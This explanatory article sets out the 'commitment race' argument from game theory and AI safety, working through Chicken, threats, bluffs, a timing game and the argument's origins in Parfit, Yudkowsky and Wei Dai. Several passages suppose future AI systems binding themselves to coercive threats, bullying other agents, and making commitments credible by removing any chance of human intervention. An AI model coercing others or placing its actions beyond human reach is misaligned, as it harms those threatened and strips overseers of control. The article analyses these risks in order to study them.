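# The commitment race argument: why capable agents might bind themselves too early

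## Commitment, threats and the game of Chicken

The commitment race argument, in game theory and AI safety, is roughly that agents able to bind themselves to a future course of action have reason to do so before others do, and so before they understand their situation. Some of them may then lock in threats or demands that clash, with disastrous results. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the best-known version in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He was thinking mainly of future AI systems able to modify themselves, but much of the reasoning would also apply to states, firms or house buyers. The argument's ideas come largely from Cold War bargaining theory, and one small game is enough to introduce them.

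### The game without commitment

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other along a straight road, and whoever swerves loses face. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the game to "brinkmanship", the policy he saw the governments of East and West pursuing in the nuclear stalemate. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to driver A and the second is its value to driver B. When the outcome is uncertain, each driver prefers the choice with the higher probability-weighted average.

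| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A *best response* is the action that serves an agent best, given what the others do. If B swerves, A's best response is to go straight, since 4 beats 3. If B goes straight, A's best response is to swerve, since 1 beats −10. When each driver's choice is a best response to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, and neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. Collins points out in *Strategic moves and commitment* that Chicken has two equilibria of this simple kind, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the one where they go straight, and the payoffs favour neither equilibrium. Both swerving gives the largest total payoff but is not an equilibrium.

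Now suppose that neither driver can commit beforehand or see what the other is doing. The natural outcome to expect is then a third equilibrium, in which each driver chooses partly at random. Let *p* be the probability that B goes straight. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p* from swerving and 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p* from going straight. A is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which happens when *p* = 1/12. The same holds for B, so each driver goes straight with probability 1/12 and has an expected payoff of 3 − 2/12, or about 2.83. They crash in one encounter out of 144 and both swerve in 121.

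The probability of going straight is only 1/12 because a driver can lose much more than he can gain. Compared with swerving, going straight gains him 1 if the other driver swerves (4 instead of 3) and loses him 11 if the other driver also goes straight (−10 instead of 1). If the crash were less bad, both drivers would go straight more often. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) analyzes a crisis between two states that has the same structure, but disaster is worth only −5 to each. The side that wins gains 1, the side that backs down loses 1, and each state escalates with probability 1/5.

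### Throwing out the steering wheel

Suppose instead that A, in full view of B, pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A can no longer swerve, so B gets 1 by swerving and −10 by driving straight. B swerves, and A gets 4, about 1.17 more than the 2.83 A could expect before. A gained this by giving up the option to swerve, which A would have used eleven times out of twelve.

A has made a *commitment*, a step that fixes an agent's later behaviour so that it will carry out a plan even if abandoning it would turn out better for the agent. A had to get rid of the wheel, and could not just say it would drive on, because B knows that A would want to swerve if B kept coming. A commitment is *credible* when others have good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out.

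*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960), explains why removing one's own options can help. Two parties who bargain usually have a range of possible deals that both prefer to no deal. Either would eventually concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so the logic of the situation does not determine which deal they reach. One party concedes when it expects that the other will not. A party that has visibly lost the power to concede creates that expectation, and the other can only accept the terms or bring about the outcome both want to avoid. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Wealth, intelligence and skill in debate may not help, and may even hurt, because an opponent can count on a clever and flexible bargainer to find a way to yield. Decades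 later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

A game has a *first-mover advantage* when a player does better by moving first, in sight of the others, than by moving second. In Chicken, if the drivers had to choose in turn, the first would go straight and get 4, and the second would swerve and get 1. Neither driver moves first in the ordinary game, but either can try to gain the same advantage by making a commitment. Commitment also helps in Slantchev's crisis game, where a state that burns the bridge behind its own army, so that it cannot retreat, gets 1 instead of an expected −0.2. Fear of a crash made the uncommitted drivers careful, but it does not restrain a driver who is sure that the other will see the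 commitment, because it makes the other driver more certain to swerve.

Throwing out the wheel helps A only if B sees it in time to respond. Slantchev and Collins both require a commitment to be observable as well as irreversible. If A throws out the wheel unseen, B still drives straight with probability 1/12. A's average result is then 4 − 14/12, or 2.83, the same as before, so A gains nothing. B must also still be able to swerve. Slantchev remarks that in the *Iliad* the Trojans repeatedly try to burn the besieging Greeks' ships, which would have left the Greeks no choice but to stay and fight.

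If A and B both throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, both go straight and each gets −10. Either driver's choice would have looked reasonable if the other had been a little slower. Schelling describes the same problem between two people bargaining by post, where a signed offer binds its sender at once but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign offers at different prices before either letter arrives, both are bound and there is no sale.

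A chance of about one in ten of such an accident can be enough to put a driver off. Suppose that each driver has one chance, at the same moment, to throw out the wheel. A driver who keeps the wheel then sees whether the other has too, and if both have, they play the ordinary game. Let *q* be the probability that B throws. If A throws, A gets 4 − 14*q* on average. If A waits, A gets 1 if B has thrown and 2.83 if not. Throwing is therefore better as long as *q* is below about 0.096. Schelling saw that recognizing that both sides might commit at once is itself a deterrent to committing.

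The risk that both drivers will commit only partly deters them from doing so. If both reason in the same way, in equilibrium each throws out the steering wheel with probability 0.096. Each then has an expected payoff of about 2.66, compared with 2.83 when neither could commit, and they crash slightly more than twice as often. Both would therefore be better off if neither could commit, although each wants that ability for itself.

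A *commitment race* is a situation in which each agent gains by committing before the others, so all commit earlier than is good for them as a group. The game above has only one moment for committing, so it can't show agents committing earlier. If the drivers could choose when to commit, each would have a reason to do so before the other, to win without both being committed to a crash. Slantchev describes this pressure in international crises, where each side has a strong incentive to take its irreversible step quickly, and in the rush both may bind themselves to a course that neither wants.

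### Threats, bluffs and promises

A driver without a steering wheel goes straight whatever happens, but many commitments are conditional. For the argument, the most important conditional commitment is the threat. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished threats from warnings. When someone declares that he will do X unless another person does Y, the declaration is a *warning* if X would be worse for the other person but not for the speaker, and a *threat* if X would be worse for both. Schelling made much the same distinction using the example of a trespasser. A landowner who says he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway, whereas one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

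The difference matters because a threat, unlike a warning, needs a commitment behind it. Once the trespasser has refused to leave, shooting him would gain the landowner nothing and do the landowner great harm. A trespasser who understands this will stay unless something has bound the landowner in advance to shoot. The landowner hopes the threat will work, because then he won't have to carry it out. Schelling argued that, contrary to a common belief, a threat doesn't have to hurt the victim more than the person who makes it. It works if the victim, convinced that the harm will follow, would rather comply. Parfit imagines a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out threats, living among people who can read one another's dispositions and never act against their own interests. The threat-fulfiller could demand the largest share of whatever they produce together, and would get it.

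A *bluff* is a pretence of commitment. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but says he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values the house, so he has no reason to believe him. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Schelling notes that the seller could still try to undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Real commitments are often like this, harder to undo than a bluff but easier to undo than throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken.

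Commitments can also benefit both sides. In a *promise*, an agent binds itself to do something the other wants. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room, but only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Both are content with that commitment, and the first driver is stuck without it. Schelling's darker example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but cannot, because the prisoner has no way to bind himself not to inform, even though a credible promise would make both much better off.

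A *demand* for the larger part of something that two parties must divide is different, because whatever one party gains, the other loses. But a device that could bind a driver to clear the lane could presumably also bind a driver never to give way, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. This makes it hard to answer the commitment race argument just by doing away with the power to commit.

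### Other races

Competitors in an arms race build up the means of doing harm, while those in a commitment race discard options. Two drivers in identical cars can therefore be in a commitment race without building anything. More weapons make a side stronger in a fight even if its opponent has not noticed them, but discarding an option in secret gains nothing.

The two kinds of race can happen together, as they did in Slantchev's account of July 1914. The European powers believed that whichever army finished mobilising first would gain a large military advantage, so they raced to be ready. Their plans were also nearly impossible to stop or reverse once under way, so each step towards readiness took away a chance to turn back. Germany's plan called for an attack on Belgium within two days of the start of mobilisation.

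A commitment race is also different from a race to build AI, in which companies or governments compete to get the technology first and the usual worry is that they will neglect safety to win. A careful developer with no rivals would avoid that race, but its AI could still enter a commitment race with other agents it met later. *The Commitment Races problem* raises the worry that even an AI with good values might bind itself badly and end up in fights with agents that have other values.

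### Why software might bind itself more firmly

Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the ways they do have are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Kokotajlo contrasts people, who cannot make themselves resolute for life just by deciding to, with an AI that might only have to change its own code. If other agents can also read that code, or reliably predict what the AI will do, the commitment becomes credible as well as firm.

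A commitment in Chicken must be both visible to the other player and irreversible, and an AI could meet one condition without the other. If nobody else can check a change to its program, the change gives them no reason to yield, just as throwing out a steering wheel has no effect on a driver who can't see it. An agent that can rewrite itself once can also reverse the change, unless the change removes its ability to rewrite itself.

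## The argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents he calls "consequentialists", which look only at the consequences of their current options and ignore how those options came about. Philosophers often use that word more broadly, so *narrow consequentialist* is a clearer name. If a robber demands such an agent's wallet at gunpoint, it compares losing the wallet with getting shot, and gives no weight to the fact that the robber arranged the choice. The argument has five premises, most of which rest partly on the one before.

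1. Narrow consequentialists make threats when they expect to gain by it, and give in to credible threats when resisting would cost them more.
2. Among such agents, whoever commits first can steer those who commit later.
3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought enough to know which commitments are wise.
4. Some agents will therefore commit in ignorance, and in particular without knowing what the others are committing to.
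5. Some of these commitments will clash, and because nobody can withdraw them, the result will be ruinous for everyone involved.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo calls narrow consequentialists both "bullies" and "cowards", and the same trait explains both labels. Suppose a victim must give up something worth 4 or suffer a harm worth 10. A narrow consequentialist gives in, however unfair the demand. Another narrow consequentialist that foresees this would want to make the threat. But like Schelling's landowner, it would need something that binds it to carry out the threat, so premise 1 leads to bullying only if the bully has some way to commit.

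The argument also requires that reputation matter little. Even a narrow consequentialist would not give up its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it thought paying would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo thinks such concerns are usually enough to stop an agent from giving in, and that the danger lies in cases where the stakes are unusually high or reputational effects are unusually weak.

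He adds that committing first can be an advantage even when agents meet repeatedly, and cites the *folk theorem* of game theory. Roughly, if the same players keep meeting and care enough about the future, almost any division that gives each more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, because the players can punish anyone who departs from it. The theorem does not determine which of these divisions they will settle on. An early commitment could therefore decide the matter, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

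Premise 2 holds only if the later agent learns of the commitment while it is still free to respond, and then gives way. Some critics deny that a sensible agent would give way. Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean that the other agents know of the commitment by the time they choose their own, not that it was made earliest in time.

People do not behave quite as the first two premises describe. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer made an offer, which a responder could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself, in view of the proposer, to reject anything below a chosen amount. A purely self-interested responder would demand 10 euros, since that leaves the proposer the same 2 euros he would get without a deal,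 and a purely self-interested proposer would gain nothing by holding out for more.

The responders committed to only about half the money. They were less aggressive than proposers in an ordinary version without commitments, though both had the same incentive to take nearly everything. In another version, both sides could commit at the same time, and the responders' demands clustered even more tightly around half. By the late rounds, pairs in both commitment versions were losing almost no money to failed deals, while pairs in the ordinary version still lost a substantial amount. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

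The experiment is evidence against any claim that the power to commit leads to ruin no matter who holds it. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's argument, whose premises are about agents without such scruples. The players also had an obvious even split to aim for and several rounds with new partners in which to learn, and an agent that makes one irreversible commitment may have neither advantage.

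### Committing before thinking enough

Even an agent that would gain by committing first has reason to wait, because it could learn more about the world and the other agents and so choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo grants this and expects agents to balance the two motives, but he claims that their wish to influence others will lead them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares their position to the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns and either can stop the game to take the larger share of a growing prize.

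| Who stops the game | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, at turn 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B, at turn 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, at turn 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B, at turn 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |

At turn 4, B gets 5 by stopping and 4 by going on, so B would stop. A can foresee this at turn 3 and would stop there, because stopping gives A 4 and letting B stop next gives A 3. By the same reasoning B would stop at turn 2, so A stops at turn 1. A gets 2 and B gets 0, when they could have had 4 each. In a commitment race, the players' understanding grows while they hold off. All would gain if all kept learning, but each can gain by stopping to commit a little before the others.

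The comparison with the centipede game supports premise 3 better than it supports premise 5. Stopping early in that game wastes most of the prize, but it can't start a war, and each player always sees what the other has done.

Economists know this pressure from other settings. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on the timing of investment, describes how players in a game with a first-mover advantage act sooner than is optimal for fear that a rival will get in ahead of them. With a second-mover advantage, each player wants the other to go first, and they may put up with costly delays instead. Premise 3 therefore needs a situation in which going first pays. Bargaining does not always provide one. When both sides in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment could commit, the proposer had nothing to gain by it in theory, because she would make the final offer anyway and could keep whatever the responder's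 commitment left. (Many proposers committed all the same, usually to half.)

Premise 3 also depends on a deadline that arrives before the agent has finished thinking. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is no urgent deadline. On its account, an agent only has to commit before it looks at the others' commitments and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the others to follow. Within those limits, it could think for as long as it liked, provided it didn't imagine the others too accurately.

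The essay's author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. Such an agent could do better by adding an exception to give in to any opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. Giving in to these opponents avoids a fight, and it cannot have encouraged them to commit, since they didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, those that commit blindly and early will win after all.

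Premise 4 introduces ignorance into the argument. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly that would have gone if she had been able to make any threat credible. He also says that years earlier he resolved to become *updateless*, which means following the policy that looked best from one's starting beliefs, whatever one learns later. He compares this to making "a bunch of commitments all at once", and is glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

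Premise 5 requires commitments that are incompatible, harmful to carry out, and impossible to withdraw once the clash becomes clear. Kokotajlo's example is a pair of AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Leaving a way out may be hard because it makes a commitment less credible. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interactions between AI systems could go wrong, commitments made through AI may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. This gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI. The survey's example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its automatic operation made retaliation more certain but left little chance of stopping a launch once it had been triggered.

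### Why AI might differ from human society

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo gives five reasons to doubt that they will be rare among AI systems too.

The first two premises are that an AI might bind itself just by changing its code, and that other agents might find its commitments easier to believe. Such an AI could even adopt a *grim trigger*, a rule of punishing a single offence forever. Kokotajlo thinks commitments are especially easy to make credible in *acausal bargaining*, where agents cannot communicate and respond only to their models of each other. An agent cannot bluff when others can read its thoughts through such models.

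More credible commitments also make some conflicts easier to avoid, since agents can bind themselves to keep the peace. But Jesse Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that greater credibility could embolden agents to make threats more often, and that the overall losses from conflict could grow. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Better ways of proving a commitment would not remove the risk of a clash, because agents would still sometimes have to commit without knowing what others had committed to.

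Third, Kokotajlo suggests that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than people are. Fourth, he thinks reputation may matter less to AI systems, because a threat may be so devastating that the victim gives in regardless of how others will see it, and because an AI may not believe there are other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. Both reasons make one-sided coercion more likely, but they give less support to the claim that both sides will be ruined. A bully that nobody can hurt does not risk ruin itself, and an AI that expects to meet few powerful agents has few rivals to race, although one would be enough.

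Finally, Kokotajlo points out that people also make brutal threats and get into destructive fights, especially where there is no government to prevent them, so he wants the AI we build to be less likely than humans to do such things.

### A timing game

One way to test whether the premises lead to ruin is to put numbers on them. Economists have studied many games in which players choose whether to act early or wait, and *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) traces the basic framework to Hamilton and Slutsky in 1990. In one version, the "action-commitment" game, a player can move early only by settling on an action without knowing whether the other is doing the same. The game below also has this feature.

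Two agents must divide something worth 6. If both wait until they understand the situation, they split it evenly. Either agent can instead commit early to a demand. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, and the remaining 1 is lost because the hasty demand fits the situation badly. If both commit early, their demands conflict with probability *q*, in which case each gets −10. Otherwise the demands are compatible, and each gets 2.5.

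| | B waits | B commits early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A commits early** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 with probability *q*; otherwise 2.5, 2.5 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by committing early and 3 by waiting. If B commits early, A gets 1 by waiting and an average of 2.5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 2.5 − 12.5*q*, by committing early too. That average is more than 1 when *q* is below 12%, so A then does better by committing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When *q* is 10%, both commit early and get 1.25 each on average, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

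Neither agent has made a mistake here. Each knows the odds and would do slightly worse if it were the only one to wait. The game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both act selfishly than if neither does. Explaining the danger to the agents would not help, but a way to bind each other to wait would.

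When *q* is above 12%, the best response to an early commitment is to wait, so the timing game becomes a game of Chicken. If *q* is 50% and both agents commit early, each gets −3.75 on average. If B commits early with probability *p*, A can expect 4(1 − *p*) − 3.75*p* = 4 − 7.75*p* from committing early and 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p* from waiting. These are equal when *p* is 1/5.75, or about 17%. As in ordinary Chicken, there are also equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits, but agents with no way to tell their roles apart will each commit early about 17% of the time.

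They then fight in about 1.5% of encounters, compared with 10% when *q* was 10%. A fight is five times as likely if both commit early, but because of that danger they rarely both do so.

If the conflict is a hundred times worse, with a payoff of −1,000 instead of −10, and *q* is still 50%, each agent commits early only about 0.2% of the time. They fight about twice in a million encounters, so each agent's expected loss from conflict is about 0.002, compared with about 0.15 when the payoff was −10.

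| Value of conflict | *q* | Each commits early | Chance of conflict | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10% | always | 10% | 1.25 |
| −10 | 50% | 17% of the time | 1.5% | 2.65 |
| −1,000 | 0.1% | always | 0.1% | 1.50 |
| −1,000 | 50% | 0.2% of the time | 0.0002% | 2.996 |

The game is greatly simplified, with only two agents and one moment when they can commit early. It also assumes that an agent that waits always gives way to one that committed early. If waiting agents sometimes refused, agents would gain less by committing early.

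### Why a catastrophe takes a mistake

When both agents know the odds and each other's strategies, a worse conflict deters them more, but not perfectly. If conflict has a payoff of −1,000, committing early is always the better choice when *q* is below about 0.15%. At a *q* of 0.1%, both agents knowingly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic war.

There is a limit, though, to what such gambles can cost them on average. An agent that waits gets at least 1 whatever the other does, so an agent with correct beliefs will never choose a gamble worth less than 1 to it. Compared with the 3 each would have if both waited, the race can cost each of them at most 2 on average, however terrible the conflict is. (The numbers measure only what the outcomes are worth to the two agents. A war that is dreadful for bystanders and merely expensive for the agents would deter them much less.)

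The limit disappears if the agents are wrong about the odds. Suppose each agent loses 1,000 in a conflict, and both believe that *q* is 0.1% when it is really 50%. Each commits early, expecting about 1.5 on average, but the true average is about −499.

They can also be wrong about each other. Suppose both know that *q* is 50%, but each is almost certain that the other will wait. Then both commit early, and the average is again about −499. Clifton describes the same thing in Chicken, where each driver may think the other so likely to swerve that going straight is the best choice. Clifton calls this *miscoordination* and stresses that it can happen to rational agents. An agent can maximize expected value given its beliefs and still be wrong about what others will do.

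The worse the conflict, the more confident the agents have to be in their mistaken belief that the other is unlikely to commit early. With *q* at 50% and conflict at −10, an agent will commit early if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 17%. With conflict at −1,000, it must think the chance is below 0.2%. It is hard to see how an agent that had considered the question carefully could be so sure about a stranger. An agent that had never considered it could commit early without being sure of anything, because it gives no weight to a possibility it has overlooked, however bad.

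This makes premise 4 more important than it first appears. Rushing harms agents that know what they are risking, but the harm is bearable. It becomes catastrophic mainly when it keeps agents from thinking long enough to see the risk, because a terrible outcome can't deter an agent that hasn't noticed it.

Kokotajlo says he does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, only that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought about preventing them. He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", calls his definition of a consequentialist somewhat fuzzy, and ends by saying he is not certain the problem is a big one. He thinks it is more likely to be big if acausal trade turns out to be real. But in a note added in September 2020, he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about. He also wrote that he would not be surprised if "solving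 bargaining" proved more important than giving AI the right values.

### Would such an agent be fooled by anything?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so could not hurt anyone. He replies that this would be nice, but that we should not count on it, and he suggests looking for other arguments of the same form that might mislead an AI.

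The timing game supports a stronger reply. When *q* is below 12%, an agent that commits early has not been fooled. If a salesman says that a discount ends tonight, a buyer can ask whether the shop will really refuse the same price tomorrow, and often it won't. An agent in the timing game that asks a similar question will find that waiting really would leave it worse off if the other agent commits first. Better reasoning therefore gives it no reason to wait, even though such reasoning would protect the buyer from the salesman.

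When *q* is much higher, say 50%, the objection is stronger, because both agents will usually wait unless at least one is mistaken. But an agent can be wrong about how unfamiliar agents will behave and still be very good at other things. An engineer who misjudges the strength of a beam can test it and use a thicker one if it breaks, but an agent that misjudges another agent's commitments may not find out until the two meet, when neither can change what it will do.

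## How the worry arose

Kokotajlo first wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, then corrected the date to 2009. A reader pointed him to a passage from 1984. Most of the people who contributed premises to the argument were trying to answer other questions.

### Parfit's island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks whether it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. He imagines a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out his threats. This person could demand the largest share of what people produce together, or even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, himself included. Parfit's answer is to become a *threat-ignorer*, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition will not threaten him, because the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller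 would then have to carry it out.

Parfit then imagines two people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. Killing him would not save the other, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. He forces the other to work for him, and the only limit on his power is that he must leave his slave's life worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in. The slave escapes by turning himself into a threat-ignorer. One day the master briefly forgets this change and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut that the slave has just picked. The slave refuses, the master carries out the threat, and both die.

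This story contains premises 1 and 2. The master threatens because he expects to gain by it, the slave at first gives in, and the terms between them depend on what each has bound himself to do. Parfit remarks that the master foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in the slave's disposition. If he had made that threat, the slave might have had no way out. So each man stood to gain by binding himself first.

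The ending also anticipates premise 5, since two commitments clash and neither man is disposed to back down. The story lacks only haste, because nothing had pushed either man to commit before he understood his situation. They die because one of them forgets something. Parfit thought the slave was right to take the risk, which was small compared with the near certainty of ending his slavery. But he also thought it was irrational to refuse the coconut, even though it had been rational to acquire the disposition that led to the refusal.

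### The 2009 exchange

The next step was a theory of rational choice that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) outlined in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted that August on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. According to *causal decision theory*, the standard account, an agent should consider only what its action will cause. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation is running. In a prisoner's dilemma, two causal agents will both defect, but two copies of a timeless agent will cooperate because each treats its choice as the other's choice too.

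Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied with a case in which the causal agent does better. Two timeless AIs are waiting to play a prisoner's dilemma, and you must design a third player, whose code they will read. Two of the three are then drawn at random to play once, without knowing whom they face. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

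Suppose you submit a causal agent, which always defects. A timeless AI has an even chance of facing its twin or your agent. If it cooperates, so does its twin, and it gets 2.5 on average. If it defects, so does its twin, and it gets 1 either way. So it cooperates, and your agent gets 6 when they play, whereas a timeless AI in your agent's place would have got 5.

Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives a larger version of Dai's case, with 99 agents of the timeless family and one causal agent. If everyone played everyone else once with Dai's payoffs, each of the 99 would get 490 by cooperating, and the causal agent would get 594 by defecting. If the 99 all defected to punish it, each would get only 99.

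Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the timeless AIs decided to defect whenever someone submitted a causal agent, to discourage designers from doing so. A designer's choice to submit a causal agent depends on how the designer expects the timeless AIs to respond, and those AIs might choose a different response. Each side would then try to fix its policy before the other. Yudkowsky listed the question of who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem.

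Dai suggested that the logical order of decisions matters, rather than the physical order. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B in effect decides first. A has to take B's decision as given, while B can treat A's decision as depending on B's.

That would make the more capable agent the second mover. Yudkowsky objected that moving second seemed to always be a disadvantage. In Chicken, an agent that decides logically second lets its opponent win every time by throwing out the steering wheel. But he argued that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, since it can always use less. He concluded that if both players want to be logically first, probably neither will be.

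This conclusion is too quick. Both drivers in Chicken want to be first to throw out the wheel, which makes a race possible, and in the game with one chance to do so, each still throws it out about one time in ten. But Yudkowsky was describing what he thought a finished theory would have to achieve, and he said his own was incomplete on this point.

Dai was not satisfied either. An agent that deliberately uses less computing power may find its opponents doing the same, or refusing to trust it. But an agent known to have little computing power seems to get the advantage of going first without trying. Dai called such agents "stupid winners" and asked why the theory should produce them. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had shown that it did. An agent too weak to simulate its opponent at all could not use timeless decision theory, and he thought it would be very odd if agents ended up competing to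 be stupider.

He also compared the causal agent to a piece of cardboard with "D", for "defect", written on it. The cardboard does go first, since nothing anyone does can change it, but for the same reason it cannot adapt to anything more complicated. Somebody also has to write on it, and if you submit the cardboard because you expect the timeless AIs to cooperate with it, they are really playing against you and can respond to your plan.

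Dai answered that a designer could hide the plan by making an agent that looks just like one that was causal from the start. Another participant replied that this would work for only a few first movers, because the more agents disguised themselves this way, the more others would suspect anything that looked like a simple defector. That reply is less reassuring about agents that are simple by accident. A further commenter imagined a child born with a mutation that makes him a causal agent in a world of timeless ones. Nobody planned this, so there is no plan to punish, and he does very well.

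### When going second is better

Yudkowsky had asked for counterexamples to his claim that moving second is a disadvantage, and he soon got some. One commenter pointed out that in war it helps to know the enemy's plans while keeping your own hidden. This is an advantage of moving second only in the logical order, because reaching a hill before the enemy can still be very valuable. The same commenter gave the example of a negotiation where neither buyer nor seller is sure of the fair price, so each may want the other to name a figure first. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that can predict its opponent always wins.

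The ability to predict an opponent can therefore help or hurt an agent, depending on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, more computing power helps. One participant proposed choosing a move by a calculation on a vast number of digits of pi that the opponent could not finish in time. Another worked out that if both sides had exactly equal computing power, each could spend nearly all of it on a calculation with no known shortcuts and play the result, so that neither could predict the other. In Chicken, an agent that can predict its opponent is easy to force into yielding. Premise 2 is true only of games like Chicken, so anyone who applies the commitment race argument to AI has to show that the important encounters between AI systems will resemble Chicken.

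Yudkowsky also held that an agent should not respond to most threats made in logical order, because responding gives others a reason to make them. It should respond to offers it wants others to make, such as a good trade of silver for gold. If an opponent has bound itself to destroy the universe unless it receives a ransom, the agent should refuse and die with the universe, even if the opponent has resolved in advance to ignore the refusal. This agent acts like Parfit's threat-ignorer, except that the universe is at stake instead of the island. Yudkowsky called these issues scary and said he would not dream of trying some of the ideas under discussion in real life.

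By the end of the exchange, Dai and Yudkowsky had shown how premise 2 might hold between agents that never meet or communicate. Dai had also found a way in which knowing less could be an advantage. But the agents that won this way were weak to begin with, and nobody had yet described a capable agent that cuts its own thinking short to win.

### From knowing less to thinking less

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) came closer. In its example, you are an AI that wants only to make paperclips. You learn that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that you therefore control a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples AI asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew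 the digit, you would have agreed to swap control, because an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is ten billion times better than an even chance of 10¹⁰.

If the staples AI is right, it is hard to say how much of your knowledge you should set aside when judging a deal. Dai asks what deal you would have made before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples AI is wrong, perhaps you should not have agreed to swap even before you knew the digit, which seems absurd when both sides expected to gain so much. In the discussion that followed, one participant first argued that you should keep everything, but later admitted that he no longer knew how to think about such decisions.

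In Dai's more practical example, two people are building an AI together and want different things from it. They can agree now on how much weight each person's goals will get, though they know too little to choose the weights well. Or they can let the AI apply a formal bargaining rule later, when it knows more. But if they wait, they may lose a deal that both would have accepted before they knew more. In the paperclip case, once the digit is known, the winner has no reason to trade and the loser has nothing to offer. Committing early helps both sides here, although the commitment race argument can make it look like pure aggression.

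The full version of premise 3 appeared in 2016, in a discussion about how to build updateless agents. Such agents have to set aside what they learn later, which is difficult with mathematical facts because an agent that is supposed to ignore a digit of pi might calculate it anyway while deciding what to do. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician working on AI alignment, proposed letting a version of the agent with very little computing power choose the policy for later, more powerful versions to carry out.

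Dai had suggested something similar in 2011 but saw a problem with it. If the early version has too little time to think, it may choose terribly, but if it has too much, it may work out what other agents are going to do and lose to them in acausal bargaining. When several groups are building AI, each has a reason to give its system less time than would otherwise be best, so that it commits before the others do and doesn't learn of their commitments first. Dai described this as a costly arms race and said he did not know how to avoid it.

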